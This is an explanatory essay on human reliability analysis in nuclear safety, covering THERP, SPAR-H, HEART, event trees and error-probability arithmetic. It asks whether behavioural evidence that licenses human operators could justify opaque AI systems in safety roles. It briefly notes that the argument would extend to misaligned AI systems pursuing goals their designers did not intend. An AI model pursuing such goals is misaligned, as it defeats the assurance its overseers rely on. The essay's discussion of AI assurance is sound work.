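# Human reliability analysis as a precedent for assuring opaque AI systems

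## Human operators in safety cases, and the argument from them to AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of safety engineering used to identify the human failures that matter to a system's safety, model them and estimate how likely they are. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Boring (2009) date its beginnings to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratory studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Its use in nuclear power began in the 1970s.

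Human reliability analysis is relevant to AI because many AI systems are opaque in the same sense as human operators. Nobody can read off a reactor operator's reasoning and check it against a specification, yet regulators license plants that rely on operators. Perhaps they could accept opaque AI systems in safety roles on similar grounds.

In many hazardous industries, companies must make a safety case for the systems they run. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a UK defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and the company works out how to meet them and shows that it has. However, a review of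 the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how the practice can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt it more because it seems plausible than because there is firm proof that it works.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can supply part of the evidence. It models how equipment failures and human failures combine into accident sequences, and estimates the frequency of each sequence. Before PRA, American regulators asked whether a plant could survive a fixed list of "credible" accidents. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) point out in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* that a chain of several failures left off the list may be more likely than a single failure on it.

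Risk models have to include people because people contribute to accidents. Forester and colleagues cite a count in which human performance problems accounted for 51% of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The figure is old, and it depends on how far back the investigator traces the causes, since a valve failure may itself result from a person's design error. The NRC lecture *Human Reliability Analysis* says that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) without human contributions is not useful for most applications.

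### The crew in the event tree

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling. An alarm sounds, and the control-room crew must start a backup cooling system by hand before the fuel overheats.

Something close to this happened in 1985 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. An operator's error led to a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, and several pieces of equipment then malfunctioned. The procedures called for feed-and-bleed cooling, in which operators pump cold water into the reactor system and let hot water out. This would have had major economic consequences. According to the NRC, the shift supervisor chose to wait for the auxiliary feedwater system to recover, and it did.

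An analyst draws the possible courses of such an accident as an event tree. The tree begins on the left with the initiating event, the upset that starts the accident, which in the example is the loss of normal cooling. The headings across the top are the functions that must then work. Engineers call these top events, and NRC's glossary entry *Top event* defines them as the systems a plant needs to stay in a safe state after the upset. An operator's action can also be a heading. The tree forks into success and failure at each heading, and every path ends in an outcome.

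The example has only two forks. The table's figures are invented: the plant loses normal cooling once in ten years, the crew fails to start the backup in time on one occasion in 100, and the pumps, once started, fail on one occasion in 1,000.

| Does the crew start backup cooling in time? | Do the pumps work? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fuel stays cool | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0989 |
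| Yes | No | Fuel damage | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001 |
| No | Not asked | Fuel damage | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |

The crew's failure accounts for about nine-tenths of the damage frequency. Real trees have more layers. A sample tree in Kelly and Boring's course has fourteen end states, only four of which are fuel damage. But the gap in reliability between the crew and the pump is realistic. Kelly and Boring estimate that people make one error in 100 to 1,000 tries on average, which is far less reliable than typical hardware, and they warn that regulators who want lower error rates are being unrealistic.

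The bottom row of the table contains a human failure event, which is a failure of a plant function caused by a person's action or inaction. The NRC prefers this term partly because it does not imply blame. If the crew has two minutes for a job that takes five, the function fails and the PRA must include the failure, even though nobody did anything wrong. The figure of one in 100 is a human error probability (HEP), which is the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion when it is called for. Unlike a yearly rate, an HEP does not depend on how often the task arises.

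An error of omission is a failure to take a required action, such as starting the backup system, while an error of commission is a wrong action, such as switching that system off when it is already running. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators stopped the high-pressure injection that was cooling the reactor because they believed the reactor system was filling completely with water. Errors of commission are harder to put in a tree, because the analyst must imagine what a misled crew might do as well as what it might neglect. Forester and colleagues noted in 2009 that HRA had until recently covered only errors of omission and still gave errors of commission limited treatment.

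### How analysts arrive at the number

Kelly and Boring divide HRA into identification, modelling and quantification. To identify what could go wrong, the analyst breaks the crew's task into steps using written procedures, training material and interviews. If normal cooling is lost, for example, the crew must notice the alarm, recognise the loss, choose the right procedure and carry it out. For feed-and-bleed cooling, the NRC's lecture distinguishes three failures: the crew never enters the relevant procedure, enters it but does not decide to act, or decides to act but makes a mistake in carrying out the action.

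The setting matters as much as the task. Forester and colleagues want the analyst to know which instruments the crew will see, how much time it will have and how well its training fits the situation, and they do not think anyone can learn this "sitting in an office". The analyst also examines actions taken before the alarm. At Three Mile Island, staff had earlier taken standby pumps out of service, so the pumps were unavailable when the plant needed cooling water.

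To model human failures, the analyst places each one in the PRA. Some go into the event tree, as the crew's failure does in the table. Others go into a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure of one system and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. A generic fault tree in Kelly and Boring's course includes an operator's failure to start the system alongside equipment failures. The analyst must also choose a level of detail, and a human failure event usually covers a whole crew action, such as starting the backup system, rather than the turning of one switch. The model must also allow for recovery, since a colleague's check or a second alarm may catch the mistake in time.

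Analysts often begin quantification by setting the HEP at 0.5, a deliberately pessimistic guess. If the total hardly changes, the failure needs no further study. In the example, the frequency of the crew's path to fuel damage rises from 0.001 to 0.05 a year, so the analyst turns to a detailed method. One of the oldest, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), splits a task into steps and takes an error probability for each from tables. Such methods draw their numbers from event records, simulators and expert judgement, in proportions that vary by method.

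The NRC's lecture puts the general idea in one line:

HEP = f(task, scenario context, performance-shaping factors)

Performance-shaping factors are conditions, such as time pressure or a poor procedure, that raise or lower the chance of error. The formula assumes that human actions are predictable in a probabilistic sense. The NRC supports this assumption by pointing out that operators perform specific tasks, often with procedures and training, and are trying to do the right thing. A nuclear PRA does not cover sabotage or terrorism.

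### Operators, pumps and learned models

An engineer who vouches for the backup pump has drawings, data on materials and a theory of how fluids move. These provide design knowledge, an understanding of a system's parts and their interaction that explains why it behaves as it does. The engineer also has the record of every test run. This is behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system or person does in tests or in service, and it can be collected without knowing how the pump works. For the crew, there are simulator sessions, examinations and reports of past events, but nothing equivalent to the pump's drawings. No engineer could have predicted from a document that the supervisor at Davis-Besse would decide to wait.

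Conventional software resembles the pump. A programmer writes each instruction, and a reviewer can compare each one with what the program ought to do. The developers of a learned model instead choose a general structure and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good enough. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) puts the number of parameters in current systems at millions or billions. A reviewer who printed out every parameter would find no instruction to start the pump when the pressure drops.

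An AI agent is a learned model joined to software that lets it act. Given a goal, the agent chooses a step, such as running a command or sending a message, observes the result, and chooses again. A reviewer can check the surrounding software by ordinary methods, but the model makes the choices.

*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes machine-learning products as black boxes whose actions are hard to interpret, with "their biases unclear and their malfunctions mysterious". On that view, opacity alone is a serious obstacle for safety engineers making a safety case.

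### The argument from operators

Defenders of opaque AI can answer that the nuclear industry has lived with opaque components from the start, and that they sit in the control room. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An operator's reasoning cannot be inspected as a design can.
2. Regulators still accept operators in safety roles.
3. That acceptance rests on behavioural evidence.
4. Such evidence can be gathered for AI systems.
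5. It would carry the same weight for them as it does for operators.

The conclusion is only that opacity does not rule out assurance, so an AI system should not be rejected for being opaque. A system might still deserve rejection for doing badly in its tests, as a trainee operator might. In its widest form, the claim would cover even misaligned systems, which pursue goals their designers did not intend.

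The British principles that ONR's report reviews illustrate the practice behind the second premise. Under them, designers should minimise dependence on human action, and every human action that safety still requires should have an HRA. The third premise concerns why regulators accept this arrangement. If they accept it partly for reasons other than observed behaviour, equivalent test results for an AI system would not provide the same grounds for acceptance. The last two premises are distinct, because a developer could record a thousand successful runs of a model, as the fourth requires, without establishing whether they are as good a guide to the next run as a thousand successful runs by a crew would be.

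ONR's report comes close to the argument in a section on treating machines as people. It suggests that once AI systems can learn widely and take complex decisions independently, regulators may do better to think of them in human terms than as complicated gadgets. It then applies the human-factors principles to a machine that has replaced the operator. The competence principle would require the machine to demonstrate its competence, presumably through engineering tests, and the HRA principle would require an understanding of the machine's failures and their likelihood. The report calls the exercise speculative and acknowledges that ordinary engineering principles might work better in a real analysis. A parallel argument from aviation uses a pilot's check ride, a flight test before an examiner, in place of a reactor crew's simulator record.

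A separate question for HRA is how reliably people work with AI tools. Suppose software advises the crew that the alarm is false, and the crew believes it. The failure is still the crew's, and the analyst must estimate how the advice changes the crew's HEP. Skogstad and colleagues expect operators who rely on a good tool to lose skill and attention, until those meant to supervise it no longer notice when they should step in. Existing HRA methods have no task types or factors designed for such tools, and their numerical values predate the tools.

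Skogstad and colleagues also consider the case in which humans no longer take part in the decision, and note that there would then be no human actions to assess. The argument from operators concerns this case. When an alarm sounds, a model instead of the crew decides whether to start the backup system, and the analyst still needs a probability for that fork in the event tree.

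## Human error probability and how THERP calculates it

The event tree for a loss of cooling needs a number for the crew's failure, and people can only check or dispute that number if they agree on what it counts. Alan Swain, the psychologist at Sandia National Laboratories who devised THERP, treated it as a matter of counting. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear*, estimates an HEP with a fraction:

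HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Suppose technicians restore valves after maintenance 10,000 times and leave a valve in the wrong position 30 times. The HEP is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.003. The analyst must decide which errors to count, since leaving a valve shut and opening its neighbour by mistake can have different consequences. The analyst must also define what counts as one opportunity for error. If each maintenance job involves ten valves, and the 30 errors occur in 30 different jobs, the HEP is 0.003 per valve but 0.03 per job.

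The "rate" in THERP's name means errors per opportunity, so a technician's HEP is not expressed per hour, unlike the failure rate engineers often use for a running pump. A pump that fails at a rate of one in 10,000 per hour has about a 0.0024 chance of failing during a 24-hour run, and a longer run raises the chance.

Machines also tend to fail more often when they are new and again when they wear out. Kelly and Boring point out that people do not follow this pattern. A person's reliability rises and falls within a day with the cycle of rest and waking, and people have bad days. HRA therefore assigns the error probability to a task under stated conditions, rather than giving each operator a curve of failures against age.

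Swain counts an action as an error only if it reduces, or could reduce, some function that the system needs. Errors include leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, out of order or too late, and doing something nobody asked for. An HEP therefore does not measure blame. A technician who follows a misprinted procedure and shuts the wrong valve has made an error in Swain's sense, though the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

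*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) also counts deliberate shortcuts as human error, as when workers depart from a procedure because they think a step is unnecessary.

### From weapons assembly to the 1983 handbook

Swain presented an early version of THERP in November 1962, at a Human Factors Society symposium on quantifying human error. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, considers it the first formal HRA method. Through the 1960s, Swain and his colleagues collected data for the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly.

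Swain's group had little data to start from. Researchers who studied people at work usually wanted to improve one particular piece of equipment, so they measured performance only on that equipment. Swain's group applied these results to other tasks, which, as Boring notes, challenged the usual assumptions about how far a psychological finding holds outside the setting that produced it.

In 1969 Swain met Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to discuss using THERP for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), which assessed accident risks at American commercial nuclear plants, then used parts of the method. Swain and his Sandia colleague Henry Guttmann later expanded the study's human error analysis into a handbook.

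Swain and Guttmann (1980) stated modest aims for the probabilities in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for comment. They expected them to be good enough to compare different arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Such comparisons can be useful even when the probabilities are quite inaccurate. If the tables make every HEP three times too high, an analyst can still tell which of two valve layouts is better. A PRA requires more accuracy, because an HEP that is three times too high makes the crew's contribution to the accident frequency three times too high.

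The draft went through several reviews. Twenty-nine specialists tried it on sample problems, and analysts used it in at least 20 American PRAs before the final version came out, according to *Research Information Letter No. 140* (Minogue, 1984), the memo with which the NRC's research office passed on the finished handbook. The final version was published in August 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278. It draws on more than 300 sources and has 23 chapters, with the tables of error probabilities in chapter 20. By then the accident at Three Mile Island had shown how much depended on operators, and the revised THERP became central to the NRC's work on plant safety. More than thirty years later, the NRC's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) still described it as the most widely used HRA method.

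### Splitting the task

THERP analysts break a job into steps by asking operators to walk or talk through it. Bell and Swain's example is a small leak of reactor coolant. They mark the critical steps in the written procedure, sketch the control panels and valve layout, and then draw up separate task tables for the control room operators and for the operator who works outside the control room. Each row describes one action and the errors a person might make in it.

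Most of the errors come from following an instruction incorrectly. Bell and Swain say that analysts only occasionally consider actions outside the procedures. For example, an analyst normally asks whether the technician restores valve 12 as instructed, and does not try to list every other valve the technician might turn for no reason.

The analyst then arranges the steps in an HRA event tree, which is smaller than the PRA's event tree and describes a single human failure event. At each step, the tree branches left for success, labelled with a lower-case letter, and right for failure, labelled with a capital.

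Boring and Gertman use an example in which operators must restore signal power (A), restore control power (B), close a valve (C) and start a pump (E). If they fail to close the valve, a second valve (D) will do instead. If they fail to start the pump, a supervisor may start it (F is the supervisor's failure to do so). The task fails along five paths, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results:

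P(failure) = A + aB + abCD + abcEF + abCdEF

The term abCD, for instance, is the chance that the operators restore both kinds of power and then fail to close either valve. Suppose that every failure has a probability of 0.01 and that no failure affects another. The total is then about 0.0201, of which 0.0199 comes from A and aB, the failures at the two power steps that have no backup. Adding a check on those steps would therefore improve reliability more than installing a third valve.

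Failures often affect each other. THERP has equations for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely. These equations can greatly change the calculated error probability when one person is supposed to catch another's mistake.

### Error probabilities for a valve

The analyst then looks for the closest match to each step in the tables of Chapter 20, which is why Boring and Gertman call THERP a task-matching approach. The entries Minogue lists include operating manual controls, selecting valves that workers turn by hand on the spot, recalling spoken instructions and noticing other staff's errors.

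The number in the table is a nominal HEP, which applies under standard conditions. Unless the handbook states otherwise, the plant is running normally, nobody is wearing protective clothing, and stress is at the level where people work best. The staff are qualified and have at least six months in the job, the surroundings are adequate, and supervision is about average for the industry. The analyst must judge whether a real plant fits this description. Bell and Swain call that judgement "highly subjective" and say only experience of several operating plants can develop it.

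Suppose a technician has finished servicing the backup pump and must reopen the valve that isolated it. If the valve stays shut, the pump will be useless when the crew needs it. The technician might forget the step or open the wrong valve. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from particular handbook entries, but their size is realistic. Boring puts typical HEPs for skilled actions between 0.001 and 0.01.

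| Error | Nominal HEP | Stress multiplier | Adjusted HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician omits the step | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Technician chooses the wrong valve | 0.003 | 2 | 0.006 |

The multiplier accounts for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience. The multipliers in THERP's tables are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. Here the analyst doubles both values because staff are hurrying to restart the plant. The multiplier would be larger for a novice in a real emergency. THERP calls the adjusted figure a basic HEP.

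The technician can only choose the wrong valve after remembering to do the step, so the probability of leaving the right valve shut is:

0.002 + (0.998 × 0.006) = 0.00799, or about 0.008

Adding the two error probabilities gives nearly the same answer when they are this small. The result is about one failure in 125 occasions, eight times the one-in-1,000 chance that the pumps in the earlier example fail by themselves.

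A PRA must also account for how long the mistake lasts. If staff service the pump once a year and a shut valve typically goes unnoticed for a month, then this mistake disables the pump about 0.0007 of the time (0.008 × 1/12). Monthly tests therefore reduce the risk even if they don't make the technician more careful.

#### Catching the mistake

In THERP, a recovery factor is anything that prevents, catches or limits the effect of an error, such as a second worker checking the valve before the pump returns to service. To include this check, the analyst multiplies the technician's HEP by the chance that the checker misses the error. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP that Swain produced in the 1980s, sets that chance at 0.1, which reduces the probability that the valve stays shut from 0.008 to 0.0008. A checker who simply takes the technician's word provides much less protection.

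Inspectors may also notice the valve later on their rounds, but the chance falls with each round. In Swain's 1978 figures, an inspector on a daily round has a 0.1 chance of noticing something out of place on the first day, 0.05 on the second and 0.025 on the third. An inspector who has walked past a shut valve a few times has probably come to see it as normal.

A checklist helps, provided that people use it properly. Swain assumed that an inspector who uses one correctly gets any single item right with probability 0.99, and one who uses it carelessly with probability 0.9. If half of inspectors fall into each group, the average is 0.945. The chance that an inspector gets all of *N* items right is then:

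P(all *N* right) = ½ (0.99^*N* + 0.9^*N*)

For ten items this comes to about 0.63. Ignoring the two groups and raising the average to the tenth power would give 0.57. The results differ because a careless inspector is likely to be careless throughout the round, so the errors cluster. An average error rate can therefore be correct for a single item but give the wrong answer for a sequence.

#### Error factors

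The handbook gives a range for every HEP. The tabulated value is the median of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that becomes a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. The range runs from the 5th percentile, which is the median divided by an error factor, to the 95th, which is the median multiplied by it. With an error factor of 3, an HEP of 0.003 has a range of 0.001 to 0.009.

Because the curve is skewed, the mean is higher than the median:

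mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

The mean is about 1.25 times the median when the error factor is 3, and about 2.7 times the median when it is 10. An analyst who enters medians in a PRA that calls for means can therefore noticeably underestimate the risk.

Bell and Swain say that the ranges rest on subjective judgement. The ranges are not statistical confidence limits, although they look like them. They are meant to cover differences between people and between plants that the adjustments for stress and experience do not capture.

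In the last part of the procedure, the analyst varies the assumptions to see how the result changes. In the valve example, suppose that clear labels would cut the nominal chance of choosing the wrong valve from 0.003 to 0.001. The total would drop from about 0.008 to 0.004. A better reminder that eliminated the chance of omitting the step would reduce the total only to 0.006. The final step in THERP's original instructions is to recommend changes and repeat the calculation until the failure rate is acceptable.

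### Diagnosis as a function of time

Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's values concern actions that follow rules, and that it had relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. A table of valve errors is relevant to a technician following a work order, but it gives no guidance on errors a control-room crew might make when it faces an alarm and must first work out what has happened.

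For diagnosis, Chapter 12 of the handbook therefore takes a different approach. It makes no attempt to list the steps of the crew's reasoning. It gives the chance that the control-room staff will fail to diagnose the problem within a certain time, and the curve falls as the time available increases. Analysts usually quote these points from the handbook's standard curve for a single abnormal event:

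| Time available for diagnosis | Chance of failing to diagnose |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

Between ten and 30 minutes, every ten extra minutes reduce the chance of failure tenfold. After that the curve flattens.

Suppose that the crew has 30 minutes from the alarm until the fuel overheats, and that starting the backup system takes ten of them. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, with a 0.01 chance of failure. If the steps for starting the system have a combined HEP of 0.002, the total is:

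0.01 + (0.99 × 0.002) ≈ 0.012

If the crew had 40 minutes instead of 30, the chance of failing to diagnose would fall to 0.001 and the total to about 0.003, a fourfold reduction. Engineers' heat and flow calculations of when the fuel overheats can therefore affect the crew's HEP more than anything the analyst learns about the crew.

Later methods also linked error probability to the time available. SPAR-H, a simplified method that takes its error probabilities from THERP, starts from 0.01 for diagnosis. According to Boring and Gertman, it raises this to 0.1 if the time is barely adequate and lowers it to 0.0001 if there is far more than enough. Many analysts now use THERP only to estimate errors in carrying out an action and use other methods for diagnosis.

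An obvious weakness of such a curve is that it treats time as the thing that matters, when a crew with a wrong idea of what is happening may hold on to it for an hour. At Three Mile Island, the indicator lights for a relief valve did not show its true position, and the operators' training had overemphasized keeping the reactor system from filling with water. More time would have helped them only if something had led them to question what they believed.

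### Where the numbers came from

The handbook's tables are for nuclear power plants, but only some of their values come from reactor control rooms. Others come from weapons manufacturing and chemical processing. Minogue also lists the space programme and oil refining as sources, and describes some of these measurements as only marginally related to running a nuclear plant. Where there were no measurements, Swain and Guttmann used their own judgement, based on experience with other complex systems and a background in experimental psychology.

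Bell and Swain defend the borrowing by arguing that the tasks are alike in the ways that affect behaviour. A worker selecting a valve from a row of similar valves responds to the same sort of cue, and makes the same sort of movement, in an oil refinery as in a reactor building. They suggest the only significant difference may be the name of the facility. They also tell analysts to replace the handbook's figures whenever better ones are available.

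This is a reasonable defence for valves and switches. It is weaker for emergencies, which may have no close equivalent in other industries, and it does not apply to values that began as judgement. A table can also give a false impression of consistency, since a figure based on thousands of observations and one based on an expert's opinion both appear as 0.003. Minogue's memo recommends the handbook but warns against "unwarranted assumptions about the precision" of human error estimates and describes the state of the art in HRA as "barely beyond its infancy".

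The NRC hoped to replace much of this material with data from simulators and plants, and it has since compiled newer data for its own methods. Experiments can test how well THERP and its successors predict the errors that crews make.

### Can a method that splits tasks describe a person who thinks?

Engineers can estimate a machine's reliability from its parts because a bearing behaves much the same in one pump as in another. Critics of THERP object that human thought has no such parts. Someone restoring a valve is also thinking about the rest of the job, remembering what a colleague said that morning and judging what the plant is doing. They argue that an error probability for "selects valve" is therefore not meaningful on its own.

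Boring and Gertman illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle they give their students. THERP puts the error probability for a routine, repetitive operation at 0.003 to 0.01. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 requires 3,996 keystrokes from the soloist. If each keystroke is a routine operation, the soloist should make 12 to 40 mistakes in every performance, which is too many for a concert pianist to keep a reputation.

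They leave their students to explain what has gone wrong. One plausible answer is that long practice has joined the notes into phrases, in which each note leads to the next, so a pianist does not perform 3,996 separate tasks. The HEP for a routine operation applies to a worker who carries out one instruction and then moves on to the next, not to every movement of a finger.

The same problem can arise in a plant. If an analyst divides a job into five steps, each with an HEP of 0.003, the chance of at least one error is about 0.015. A colleague who divides the same job into 50 smaller steps and gives each the same HEP will get about 0.14, even though the technician does the same work. Boring confirms that HRA has no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, and says this makes it hard to compare results from different methods.

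A further difficulty is that an operator who misunderstands the situation may carry out every step perfectly and still do the wrong thing. The operators at Three Mile Island did this when they deliberately stopped the cooling water. A table of switch errors would have made their action look very unlikely, because it gives only the chance of pressing the wrong button by accident.

Defenders of THERP can reply that the method breaks down the task, not the technician's thinking. An HEP is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and both can be counted without knowing what the technician was thinking. If a certain kind of technician, working under certain conditions, leaves about three valves in every thousand in the wrong position year after year, an analyst can use that figure without a theory of attention or memory. The method does require task types that analysts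 can recognise and error rates that stay stable within each type. The diagnosis curve fits this reply well because it assigns a single probability to all of the crew's reasoning.

The reply also explains that, to avoid the pianist's 40 mistakes, the analyst must divide the job into the same steps for which errors were counted. If the table gives a figure for restoring a valve, the analyst should treat that as one step and not split it into walking over, reaching out and turning the handle.

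Defenders of opaque AI models can give the same reply, since it does not depend on access to the operator's mind. But an assessor who counted a model's failures would also have to show that the model's tasks fall into recognisable types and that its error rate is stable within each type. Data on how often people make errors when operating valves cannot establish either point for a model.

Even for people, the reply is convincing only when a task is done often enough to measure an error rate. Technicians restore valves every week, so analysts can correct the error rate for that task if it is wrong. Almost no crew has faced any particular severe accident, and no two accidents are quite alike. The analyst must then decide which familiar task the crew's problem most resembles, and another analyst may choose a different one.

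## Performance-shaping factors

THERP uses performance-shaping factors (PSFs), conditions such as stress and inexperience, only to adjust the error probabilities in its tables. Later methods made PSFs the main part of the calculation. In these methods, analysts start from a very general error rate and adjust it for the conditions the crew will face, rather than looking for the familiar task that most resembles the crew's problem. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes the older task-matching approach as inflexible and prone to mismatches.

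Analysts can use PSFs, like error counts, without knowing what an operator is thinking. If crews misread crowded panels three times as often as well-spaced ones, an analyst who finds a crowded panel at a new plant can triple the HEP. The analyst only needs to recognise the condition before an accident and have grounds to expect the same effect on the new plant's crew.

Stress is harder to observe than a crowded panel. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) points out that everyone handles stress a little differently and that the analyst cannot predict who will be on shift. Before rating stress as high, it recommends looking for a situation outside the operators' experience or training. Training records can help establish whether the situation meets that test, but nobody can measure in advance how anxious a particular supervisor will feel.

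### SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) dates from 1995. Its developers wanted a method that NRC risk analysts could use without the training and time that THERP requires. They replaced THERP's many task types with two, diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from working out what a set of alarms means to deciding to act, and has a base HEP of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and has a base HEP of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues expect almost every human failure event to involve both, because people rarely act without first deciding to.

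Boring and Blackman trace the base value for actions to an estimate in the Reactor Safety Study for operating a switch by mistake, and to several THERP entries of the same size. The base value for diagnosis is THERP's figure for failing to diagnose a problem within 30 minutes. It is ten times the 0.001 on THERP's standard curve because it comes from a more pessimistic table meant for screening.

The analyst then rates eight factors:

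| Factor | Example of an adverse condition |
|---|---|
| Available time | The crew has only just as much time as the job takes |
| Stress | Unexpected alarms, or constant loud noise |
| Complexity | Several faults at once, with ambiguous signs |
| Experience and training | Less than six months of relevant experience or training |
| Procedures | A procedure that leaves out information the crew needs |
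| Ergonomics | A failed instrument, or poor labels |
| Fitness for duty | Fatigue, illness or distraction |
| Work processes | A shift handover that omits ongoing maintenance |

Each factor has several levels, and each level has a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for normal conditions, more than 1 for worse conditions and, for some factors, less than 1 for better ones. The analyst multiplies the base HEP by the multipliers for all eight factors.

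A factor should differ from 1 only if the analyst has enough information to judge it and believes it affects this task. Missing information therefore has the same effect on the result as normal conditions. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a plant will get the base HEP, which may look reassuring.

Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting the same influence twice. A complicated job takes longer, so an analyst might rate both complexity and available time as adverse when there is only one underlying problem. In that case, they recommend choosing the main driver of performance. They allow several adverse ratings only if each factor would cause trouble by itself.

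#### When the product exceeds one

Suppose that the crew that has lost normal cooling has barely enough time for diagnosis, is under high stress because of unexpected alarms, and must read a badly designed panel. Let the multipliers be 10, 2 and 10. Their product is 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2.0, which is not a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases:

HEP = N·P / (N·(P − 1) + 1)

*N* is the base HEP and *P* is the product of the multipliers. Here the HEP is 2.0 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67.

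The formula multiplies the odds of failure by *P* instead of multiplying the probability. A base HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99, which is a probability of 200 ÷ 299, again about 0.67. However large *P* becomes, the result never reaches 1. When *N·P* is small, the correction changes almost nothing.

The 2005 version of the method calls for the correction when three or more factors are adverse. Whaley and colleagues instead apply it when the uncorrected human error probability (HEP) would be greater than 1, which can make the estimate fall as conditions get worse. If *P* is 80, the uncorrected HEP is 0.8. If one more adverse factor doubles *P* to 160, the uncorrected HEP is 1.6, which the formula reduces to 0.62. Correcting both figures gives 0.45 and 0.62, which are at least in the right order.

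The analyst calculates the action part separately and combines it with diagnosis. If only the high stress affects the action, its HEP is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, and the total is:

0.67 + 0.002 − (0.67 × 0.002) ≈ 0.67

Improving the switch would make no noticeable difference to this crew, while a better panel or ten more minutes could make a large one.

Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of one in 100,000 for any single HEP. They note that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an HEP of one in a million would be about as small as the chance that such an operator dies of one during the hour in question. The estimate would also omit many other unlikely causes of failure.

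#### Where the multipliers came from

SPAR-H's developers took the multipliers from THERP where they could and otherwise used expert judgement. According to Boring and Blackman, there was little evidence on how much worse an unfit operator performs, so the 1995 version used a deliberately pessimistic multiplier of 25. The developers gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10 because they thought its effect would resemble that of poor training or missing procedures. SPAR-H also used 10 for missing procedures, although the THERP entry they cite suggests only a twofold effect.

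The multipliers below 1 have weaker support. THERP had no formula for conditions that improve performance, so the developers inferred these values without any direct link to THERP or to measurements. They kept the reductions in error probability small to avoid overstating the benefit.

Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and may not multiply in the way the method prescribes. If only one condition is slightly adverse, an error in its multiplier has a limited effect. But the crews that most need analysis may face three strongly adverse conditions, and the result then depends heavily on a assumption nobody had properly tested about how the factors combine.

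### HEART and the length of the list

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, also multiplies a base value by factors, but lets the analyst apply a factor in part. J. C. Williams developed it in the 1980s while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, report that it has nine general task types, each with a base HEP, and 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst decides what proportion of the maximum applies:

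multiplier = (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

In their example, an operator restores a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The base HEP is 0.003. The operator is inexperienced (maximum 3, proportion 0.4), must work in the opposite way to a familiar technique (maximum 6, proportion 1.0) and underestimates the risk (maximum 4, proportion 0.8). The multipliers are therefore 1.8, 6 and 3.4, and the HEP is:

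0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 ≈ 0.11

If a calculation gives more than 1, the analyst simply uses 1.

HEART is quick, and engineers in many industries use it. Its weak point is that the proportion is a matter of opinion. If a second analyst gives the opposite technique a proportion of 0.5, its multiplier falls from 6 to 3.5 and the HEP from 0.11 to 0.06. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can get very different results for the same task. They also see a risk of double counting, because some of the conditions are already implicit in the task descriptions.

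Boring finds that HRA methods use anywhere from a single factor, usually time, to 50 or more, and doubts whether the longer lists have improved HRA. A long list lets the analyst describe a situation in more detail, but it also creates more overlap between factors and more combinations for which there is no data.

Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses factor analysis to shorten the list of factors. The analysis finds groups of conditions that tend to occur together in the data, and Groth merges the conditions in each group. The same technique identifies combinations that raise the chance of error by more than their separate effects would suggest. Fatigue and a poor procedure might be such a combination, if tired crews manage well with clear instructions but cannot make up for bad ones. Multiplying the two separate effects would then underestimate the risk.

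### Three Mile Island and the error-forcing context

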